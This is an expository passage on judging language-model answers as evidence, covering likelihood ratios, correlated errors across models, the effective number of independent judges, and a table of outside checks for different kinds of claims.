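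*Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) describes an experiment with the same structure, using artificial business records such as the dispatch state of a warehouse. The researchers chose each record's true value at random from two options, so a model could not know it from training. The model received three earlier reports from AI assistants and a warning that they might be outdated or wrong. These reports could help only to the extent that something had connected them to the record. The verification step reads the record directly and does not ask the model to agree.

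### Evidence that shares an error

With several pieces of evidence, it is tempting to multiply their ratios. Two models that each have a ratio of 4 would raise even odds to 16, or a probability of 94%. But if the second model always repeats the first one's answer, right or wrong, it adds nothing and the probability stays at 80%. The correct rule for two pieces of evidence is

$$\frac{P(E_1,E_2\mid T)}{P(E_1,E_2\mid F)} = \frac{P(E_1\mid T)}{P(E_1\mid F)} \times \frac{P(E_2\mid E_1,T)}{P(E_2\mid E_1,F)}.$$

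The second ratio compares only cases in which the first piece of evidence is present. Multiplying the separate ratios is correct if the sources are independent both among true claims and among false ones.

In the date-of-birth example, learning that a person is very popular raises the odds of a correct answer from 0.40 to 1.08, a ratio of 2.7. Multiplying the new odds by the detector's overall ratio of 3.5 would give a probability of 79%, but the calculation for popular subjects gave 74%. Popularity and the detector both mainly help identify errors about obscure people, so multiplying their ratios counts some information twice.

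A model can repeat the same error each time it answers a question. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further attempts. Semantic entropy looks for disagreement between answers, so it could hardly detect these errors. Its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. Probes also did worse. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a probe's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Fifteen matching answers and a favourable probe reading may therefore reflect a single mistake. Larger models made no fewer of these errors, although they made fewer errors of other kinds.

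Using a second model was more useful. On questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly made the same error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made that error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues also gave the first model's answers to a second model and trained a probe on the second model's activations. Combining this probe with the first model's probe raised the score from 0.79 to 0.87.

### How often different models make the same mistake

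Other measurements show more overlap between models, particularly on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 questions and 71 models on another 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

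Almost any model is prone to choosing certain wrong options, which accounts for part of this. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for it by estimating how likely other models were to choose each question's wrong answers. Across 703 pairs of models and ten benchmarks, the models in a pair still shared wrong answers more often than expected. On a scale where 0 is the expected level and 1 is the maximum, the average was 0.17 for pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.09 for the least similar pairs.

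One can express the effect of shared errors as an effective number of independent sources. For $k$ sources whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families make judgments such as whether one sentence follows from another. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. People also disagreed about many of these items, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

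The errors of more recent models may overlap even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better in 400 cases. The models averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which gave the three an effective number of 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models had an effective number of 3.75 on the same cases. The effective number measures independence rather than accuracy, and the majority vote of the three newer models was right 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the ten small judges, counting ties as wrong. Judging responses is also a different task from stating facts.

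Two other tests used questions closer to those people ask models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority answer was right on only 84.3%, less often than the best single model (90.5%). In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some correlation is expected because a surprising event makes most forecasters wrong together, but the paper gives typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

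Agreement is better evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gave the same problems to models from different companies. On 60 problems from a mathematics competition with numerical answers, the models never all agreed on the same wrong answer. They did so on 3% of a set of graduate science questions and 14% of a set of general questions with up to ten options. In Liu's model, the chance that $M$ models all give the same wrong answer is

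$$s^M \times P(\text{all } M \text{ are wrong}),$$

where $s$ is the chance that a wrong model picks the most tempting wrong answer. For four models, $s^4$ is 0.66 if $s$ is 0.9, but only 0.008 if $s$ is 0.3. Errors about an obscure person's birthplace should scatter over many cities. For Obama, though, Chicago is much more tempting than other wrong answers, so models that learned from similar text could well agree on it.

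An observer can measure agreement between sources as a single piece of evidence instead of multiplying doubtful likelihood ratios. Suppose two models and a probe all favour 90 of 100 similar true claims and 30 of 100 similar false ones. Their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 3, whatever their separate ratios are. Without such a test, the observer is safer relying on the best single source and looking for another that would fail for a different reason, such as a civil register. Ten models that all lack the X-ray add nothing, because each has a ratio of 1.

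### What to check for each kind of claim

For an appearance claim, the ratio depends on how different people's writing would be if the claim were false. If ripe bananas were blue, a lot of text about fruit, cooking and paint would be different. If a rare beetle had green legs instead of brown ones, hardly any text would change, so a model's answer about the beetle's legs is little better than a guess based on other beetles.

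| Kind of claim | What supports it | What defeats it | Decisive outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored fact: "Obama was born in Honolulu" | The model, or a detector applied to it, has a good record on similar questions about equally well-known people | The model is usually wrong about such subjects, or a strong association, like the one with Chicago, explains the answer equally well | The birth record |
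| Appearance: "Ripe bananas are yellow" | Sighted people often have reason to mention it | It depends on a detail that people seldom describe, or the answer only repeats what is typical of similar things | Looking at several examples, or measuring the colour |
| Present-particular: "This X-ray shows pneumonia" or "These tests passed" | The input or tool log shows that the system had access, and its answers have varied correctly with the facts in similar cases | The image or test result never reached the system, or the answer stays the same when the evidence changes | A radiologist's examination of the X-ray and the patient, or running the tests again |
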